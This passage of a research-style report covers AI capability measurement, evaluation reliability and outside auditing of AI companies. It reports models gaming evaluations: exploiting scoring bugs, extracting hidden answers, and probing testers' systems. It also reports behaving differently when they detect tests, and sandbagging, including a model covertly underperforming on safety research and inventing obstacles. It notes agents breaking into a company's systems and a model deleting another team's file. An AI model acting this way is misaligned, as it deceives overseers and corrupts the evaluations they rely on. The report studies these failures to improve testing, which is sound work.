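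The models did worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both results fit an earlier finding in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Progress had sped up on three of its measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models by trial and error.

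One model can therefore have very different horizons on different kinds of task. In April 2026 METR and Epoch AI reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI system must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. METR describes systems completing jobs that would take people weeks, including recreating a 16,000-line program, when its main chart stopped at 16 hours. MirrorCode is an unusually favourable case because the original program shows exactly what the copy should do. By contrast, Kwa reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

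Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is so unrealistic that we can learn almost nothing from it about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. METR's own paper concedes much of the factual basis for this argument, including that its tasks are marked automatically, involve no other people or AI agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR took its human times from a small and biased sample of people. These objections are a good reason not to use the hours on the chart to estimate how many jobs AI could replace. They matter less for comparisons between models, since all the models face the same tasks and are measured against the same human times.

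In July 2026, METR also proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the AI system achieves more. The measure does not depend on time or on a pass mark. The first trial used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR calls that figure very uncertain. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. For two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the apparent progress was only random noise.

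### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), can outlast any single benchmark, because hard new ones take over as old ones saturate. It relies on item-response theory, which examiners developed to compare people who sat different papers. In its basic form, the theory gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope k. It then assumes that

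expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−k(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Suppose k is 0.1 and an easy benchmark has difficulty 140. A model with capability 150 should score 73% on it, and 27% on a harder benchmark with difficulty 160. If enough models have been tested on both benchmarks, the index can compare an old model tested only on the easy one with a new model tested only on the hard one. The same method works within a single field, and Epoch AI has a version for cybersecurity. Anthropic also keeps its own index.

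ECI and the time horizon are closely related. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR ties its scale to human working time, which is measured outside the test. Epoch AI doesn't use an external measure like this, so it can include benchmarks on which no human expert has been timed. But this leaves ECI's unit with no meaning of its own, so one ECI point can't be described in the way an hour of work can.

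A single index value hides how a model's abilities vary across tasks. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at reading images may get the same value as one with the opposite strengths, so the value is of little use for forecasting progress in robotics.

### Are the steps equal?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure supports claims that AI is accelerating or that one model was a bigger leap than another. Such claims compare the sizes of gains in capability. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody has shown that one more point on a benchmark or index is the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale.

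More data will not solve this, because the scores determine only the order of the models, and the relative size of the gaps between them depends on the choice of item-response formula. For example, three models with index values of 130, 140 and 150 are separated by equal gaps. If we replace every capability C with 2^(C/10), convert the difficulties in the same way, and rewrite the formula to undo the change, it predicts exactly the same benchmark scores, but the second gap is now twice the first.

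Time horizons have the same weakness, even though they are measured in familiar units. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how much harder tasks become for AI systems as they take humans longer. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

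However, forecasters seldom need the true distance. To predict when a model will be able to do a week-long task, they need a measure that has risen regularly and that they can connect to events in the world. Task length in hours meets both conditions reasonably well. METR's fitting method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the estimates into a steady trend, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Some claims about pace also don't depend on the choice of scale. If progress suddenly speeds up in a particular month, the chart will bend in that month under any smooth rescaling, although a gradual acceleration can disappear.

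The reply works for forecasts of particular milestones if the forecaster states them in hours or some other concrete unit, but not for statements about capability in general. Gringras and Salahshoor's finding that academic papers lag behind the best public models depends only on how the models rank. Their estimate that the gap grows by about four ECI points a year is meaningful only if a point represents the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale.

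### Checks against real work

A ranking of models also doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI values.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) checks SWE-bench Verified in more detail. Maintainers of the projects behind the benchmark read each proposed change and decide whether to accept it. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one.

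Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. METR treated that rate as a perfect score, so a model with 34% approval would count as 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the models' adjusted approval rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores.

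Some rejections were about untidy code or a project's house style, but others were more serious because the change broke something else or failed to solve the reported problem. Scores changed little when METR counted every change that maintainers thought was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, and were still about half of what the tests suggested.

The study does not show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the change after the maintainer's comments, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. METR also found weak evidence that approval was rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but this mostly vanished when it looked only at models that had been the best of their time, so the trend is too fragile to use in a forecast. The gap between approval and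 test scores is well supported for this benchmark and the models tested, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

Company data may show the trend better. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies, citing figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. The length of task that models could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. But four months is a short period, and the tasks staff choose to hand over may change as the models improve.

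Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI systems on freelance projects that clients had paid for. It uses no automatic tests, and a project counts as a success if the AI system's work is judged at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

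This is strong evidence that recent progress is not limited to tests that a computer can mark. It also makes the merge study, which used models from 2024 and 2025, a poor guide to what current systems can do. The apparent size of the improvement again depends on the scale. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold, while the failure rate fell by only two-fifths, from 97.5% to 58.7%. The failure rate may matter more to a client, because somebody still has to inspect every project to find the failures.

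## Tests that a model can cheat on, recognise or underperform on

The measurements in the last section assume that the model did the task and performed about as well as it would outside the test. Neither assumption is safe any more. A model cheats if it gets the score without doing the work, for example by finding the answer in a file. If nobody notices, the estimate of its capability will be too high. A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use, which can bias the estimate in either direction. A model may also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and this makes the estimate too low.

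Sandbagging and weak elicitation both lower a model's score. Weak elicitation is the tester's fault, and a better set-up would raise the score. A sandbagging model does worse because of something in the situation, such as a sign that the task tests dangerous knowledge, and more tools or time may not help. "Sandbagging" suggests intent, but researchers also use the word for models that people have trained, deliberately or by mistake, to fail under certain conditions.

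### Scores without the work

Models from several developers were cheating on METR's tasks in early 2025. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), they exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the set-up, and some of their scores were impossibly high. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them, so they had not misunderstood the tasks.

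Cheating can produce a plausible score, which is harder for testers to spot than an impossible one. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when a model solves a task with information it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model with internet access could look up the published fix. Unlike ordinary contamination, this happens during the test, so filtering the training data does not prevent it. NIST had people confirm each case its software detected, but warns that the software may have missed others.

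### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating made METR's entire pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model, unusable. OpenAI had given METR online access to the final model and to a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its programming tool, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account.

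When METR ran Sol on its time-horizon tasks, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. METR defined cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR then had to decide how to count these runs. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person a day. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the five runs, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. The 50% horizon is therefore shorter than a day under one rule and longer than a day under the other two, although the model did exactly the same things. For Sol, the rules gave these results:

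| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | none given |
| Discard | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is log₂(270/11.3), or about 4.6 doublings, which is some 16 months of progress at the then-current doubling time of 105 days. The interval around the standard figure, from 5 to 40 hours, covers three doublings, or about ten months. How cheating was counted therefore affected the estimate more than the sampling error that METR's interval usually expresses.

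Each rule also makes a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, which probably makes the estimate too low. But any cheating that the reviewers missed still counts as success, so 11.3 hours is not a firm minimum. Counting cheating as success treats finding an answer as equal to working it out. Discarding the runs assumes that Sol's cheating was unrelated to whether it was stuck. If Sol cheated mostly when it was stuck, discarding removes mostly failures and inflates the estimate. Discarding also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

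METR did not endorse any of these figures. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range its tasks can measure, the 71-hour figure is too uncertain to use, and the 11.3-hour figure depends heavily on how well METR detected the cheating and how it chose to treat it. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the same model might have had a different result under a different set-up.

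Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a person barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots. It also notes that METR's standard figure for GPT-5.6, 11.3 hours, is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and lower than Claude Mythos's. A forecaster who plotted only that figure would have concluded that OpenAI's newest model was no better than one Anthropic had released four months earlier.

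METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This is a sensible basis for judging the risk of one model, but forecasters cannot use Sol as new evidence that the trend has continued, because METR had already assumed that it had.

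### How often current models cheat

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an automated monitor that reviewed each run for actions outside the task's rules. Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. The measured rates of cheating are lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

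AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and thinks the details of training matter more. Asking the models about their cheating did not help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI had set up one test wrongly, which made it impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to reach AISI's own test systems that it set off a security alert. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. This makes the results more trustworthy but delays them, and forecasters need them while the model is still current.

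The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026. It covers cheating by 20 models on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. A model cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, a model that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

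These are some of the rates, from Gray Swan and from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between Google's two models fits AISI's view that cheating depends on how a developer trained the particular model. Small differences near the top mean little, because each rate is an average over only 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in one run in five of a single scenario, and never in the others, would score 0.8%. The difference between 4% and 60% is much too large to arise this way. A forecaster should therefore trust an unreviewed benchmark score less from Grok 4.7 than from Astra.

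Cheating rates measured on one kind of task do not apply to other kinds. Sol cheated more than any earlier public model on METR's tasks, but Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card gives a much lower figure for misbehaviour in everyday programming. In simulations based on OpenAI employees' real coding tasks, about one task in 400 included an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Not all cheating would meet that description, so the figures measure different things. Even so, to find out how much cheating has inflated a capability score, a tester has to look for cheating in the runs that produced that score.

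### Models that recognise a test

A low cheating rate may be partly a result of the test. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. With this statement, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

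Fable 5.2 also did well on a larger set of honeypots, cheating in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had unintended flaws. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The results may help explain why Fable 5.2 did much better than Opus 5.5 on those honeypots but tied with it on Gray Swan's tests, because a model that is good at spotting honeypots will look most honest where they are most obvious.

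METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) examines how well models can distinguish alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, from capability tests. AI agents acting as investigators explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a honeypot (a planted opportunity to misbehave). The study does not measure how well models distinguish tests from real work, because both groups are tests. But a model that can tell when a test is about its behaviour could behave well there and differently elsewhere, so good results on alignment tests are weaker evidence of how it will behave in a capability test or in real work.

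A model that recognises a test may still behave worse in it than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six OpenAI models respect a warning that they meet during a long task, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

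The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones, where there was no test. The model's guess about the test's purpose mattered most. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, presumably because it treated the genuine warning as an attack.

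That comparison alone could reflect some other difference between the cases, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered the rate. The line in peralice's experiment included the benchmark's purpose as well as the fact that it was a benchmark, which may be why the line had such a large effect.

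The test cases only roughly matched real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. The result still rules out a simple correction, such as lowering every safety score by ten points to allow for test awareness, because nobody knows in advance whether the bias is positive or negative. The models' ranking is more reliable than their scores. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use.

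Capability tests have the same problem. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it added false labels to some tasks to suggest what kind of test they came from. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the model refused more tasks when the label suggested a test of dangerous cybersecurity abilities, and it rarely mentioned the label in its answer. A tester who counted those refusals as failures would have underestimated what the model could do for a user whose request looked harmless. OpenAI also found that its o3 and later models reasoned more about how they were being graded as capabilities training continued, in capability tests and games as well as in alignment tests.

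Models now recognise far more often that they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research recalls that he and his colleagues first saw this awareness arise spontaneously in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in 1 or 2% of cases. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. These percentages are not comparable with Hobbhahn's, which counted only what the model wrote. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic does not report how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers know that the audit is less reliable but cannot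 correct for it.

Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5. This is not necessarily reassuring, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed tests without writing it down. Visible reasoning is becoming a less useful check in general, because newer models can do more without putting it into words.

One partial remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model write the next reply. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models suspect a test about as often in these replays as in real use, which is not true of traditional tests. OpenAI also compared the predictions with behaviour after release, for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the new frequency better than the previous model's rate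 did in eight of 11 comparisons, and better than deliberately difficult prompts did in all four.

When a replayed task involves tools, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can still let the tested model recognise the test. Replays also cover only what users have already asked for. They are good for estimating how a model will behave in ordinary work, but they cannot show whether it could help to build a weapon if nobody in the sample asked for that.

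### Performance below ability

In late 2026 OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety research. For example, it abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. The researchers built a test with matched programming tasks, presenting some as safety research and the others as capabilities research. thezvi quotes the results in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

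The tester put the same effort into both versions, so weak elicitation cannot explain the difference. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says that there is no evidence the underperformance was strategic, and suggests that the model found the tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse them openly. The 16% score is the better estimate of Astra's programming ability, but a forecast of how much Astra will help safety researchers should use the lower score, because they will encounter the same underperformance in their own work.

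OpenAI could measure the gap because it had guessed what triggered it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the tester does not know the trigger. One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to sandbag, or perform below their ability, unless the input contained a "password", so that the researchers could prove the ability was still there. One of these two imitated a weaker model on a broad range of tests, and the other underperformed only on hacking tasks. The other three models did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd habits to raise false suspicions. A second team then had to identify which models were sandbagging.

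After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team had classified one model out of five correctly. It suspected all three honest models of sandbagging, and was confident that only one model was fit for release, which was in fact a sandbagger. The researchers then gave the team another 80 hours and let it train the models. It got two out of five right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

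Restoring the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task brought both sandbagging models back to full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. This matters less to a forecaster, because if one demonstration is enough to raise the score, the higher score is the better estimate of capability, whether the model had been sandbagging or the tester had not drawn out its full ability.

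The success may not extend to every kind of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform unless given a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform of their own accord, and they used only tests with clear right answers. Demonstrations of other tasks did not work, so a tester needs a correct example of the same task on which the model may be underperforming. Such an example is easy to provide for a multiple-choice question but hard to provide for a task that no tester can do.

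Running more tests of the usual kind adds little reassurance if they can all fail for the same reason. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, argues that many current tests share the same weaknesses: the models probably know they are being tested, the testers may not have elicited the models' full ability, and sandbagging could go unnoticed. Training the model on demonstrations gives a more independent check, but the tester needs permission to train it, and METR's list of what OpenAI provided for Sol does not include that permission.

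## Outside testing and what each level of access can show

An outside evaluator is independent of the developer and tests its models or reviews its evidence. Evaluators can examine only what the developer lets them see, which can range from just the product on sale to internal data and staff. A statement such as "we found no dangerous capability" means little unless readers know how much access the evaluator had.

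### Testing the model

Anyone with an account can test the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most outside assessments still use only public products and public information. Such tests show what ordinary users can do with a model. They measure dangerous abilities poorly, because a refusal is ambiguous. A model that won't explain how to grow a pathogen may lack the knowledge, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. This kind of testing also can't start until the developer releases the model.

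Access before release gives evaluators an earlier start. In 2025 OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI used this access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two weaknesses but at first wrongly thought that attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time.

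Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from before Sol's release. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (secretly working against its developer) than those models did. This finding is reassuring only to the extent that the earlier models were safe. Early testers may also have only a few weeks, and the developer may change the model before releasing it.

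A version without safeguards lets testers measure what a model can do without refusals obscuring the result, and the model's raw reasoning can reveal that it cheated or suspected it was being tested. METR had both for Sol but still could not get a usable time horizon. Britain's AISI had similar access when it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that AISI received model variants with some protections lifted and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. AISI and OpenAI met weekly, and AISI's work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Even with this access, testing a model does not show how the company's own staff use it.

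### Documents and staff inside the company

An evaluator with access to confidential documents can check whether a company's safety argument follows from evidence that the public has not seen. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had a version with five passages that are not in the public one. It also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

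METR did something similar at four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR non-public information and access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed, but the report states that no company removed anything important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Such access is valuable for forecasting, but a company's staff write its documents and answer the questionnaires. An evaluator can check these for contradictions, but it is much harder to find out what they omit.

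Outside researchers who work inside the company have a better chance of noticing missing data. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they stayed for six, over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They might well have missed those gaps if OpenAI had just sent them a file and set a deadline for their review.

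Access also creates more work than a small team can do. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team's own tools therefore had some of the same reliability problems it was investigating.

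An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's, and can also compare written policy with what staff do. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes such evaluators observing models during training, talking directly to employees and checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Even embedded evaluators cannot rule out that someone is hiding a project from them.

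### What kind of assurance an assessment gives

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI companies. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own work, from robustness, in which they test the same safety claim with their own methods. A developer can also hire outsiders for supplementation, to provide expertise or staff that it lacks.

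Confirmation can mean rerunning the developer's tests, reviewing their design or examining the reasoning from results to conclusions. Each check misses something. Rerunning a flawed test gives the same flawed answer, and reviewing only the design won't reveal a bug that appears when the test runs. Rerunning a test also requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which evaluators often struggle to get. Robustness testing is more useful than confirmation for a forecaster who suspects that the developer failed to bring out a model's full ability, because a second team may succeed where the first did not. Under the Forum's approach, the developer decides when these checks and tests happen and how deep they go.

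In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for audits of AI companies that are closer to financial audits. Outsiders with secure access to confidential information would verify a company's safety claims and assess the company as a whole, including the models it uses only internally. The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect |
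|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, its reasoning and some confidential information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some access to the model's internals, internal records and interviews across departments | Cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
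| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Active attempts to deceive the auditors |

Auditors could already work at AAL-1 when the proposal appeared. It estimated that AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing.

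For capability forecasts, the most important limitation of AAL-1 is that it can miss abilities that require sophisticated elicitation. One of the proposal's sample conclusions is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A forecaster could accept that conclusion and still believe that a skilled team with six months would get a different result. AAL-2 auditors would have time to look for sandbagging and would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, but they would still assume that the company was not actively deceiving them.

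Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

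On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague.

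This is the highest of three tiers. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

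OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Each of its four assessors has a particular task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would catch them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to date.
- Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
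- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The table compares the main terms. Most details of OpenAI's agreements come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the company and the assessors, and from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic describe Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), is the source for its right to request delays.

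| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | One agreed subject for each assessor, with a second METR study under discussion |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | The internal messaging system; for Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds over feasibility, security or intellectual property |
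| Talking to staff | Encouraged | Apollo needs approved contacts but can ask for others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Confidential information; for Apollo, this can include evidence behind a conclusion, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly object to redactions | Assessors publish their own findings; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
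| Delay | Neither Reuters nor Clubic mentions a right to delay | OpenAI can request one |

OpenAI's terms give outside assessors much less than employee-like access. Apollo has four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

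A narrow assessment with the right data can settle more than a broad one that yields only impressions. Apollo will test specific claims, such as that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, and it can examine training data and flagged incidents to do so. But OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so forecasters will probably learn little from them about how capable its internal models are.

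Apollo's most restrictive rules cover conversations with OpenAI staff. If an employee without approval contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

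Employees also have to be willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026). According to thezvi, they had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the communications. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be cautious with an assessor, so hearing fewer complaints would not show that there are fewer problems.

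### How redaction changes the evidence

METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, a separate project from the embedded team, shows the effect redaction can have even under relatively favourable terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews. That is close to AAL-2 in time and access, though the study covered one question rather than the whole company.

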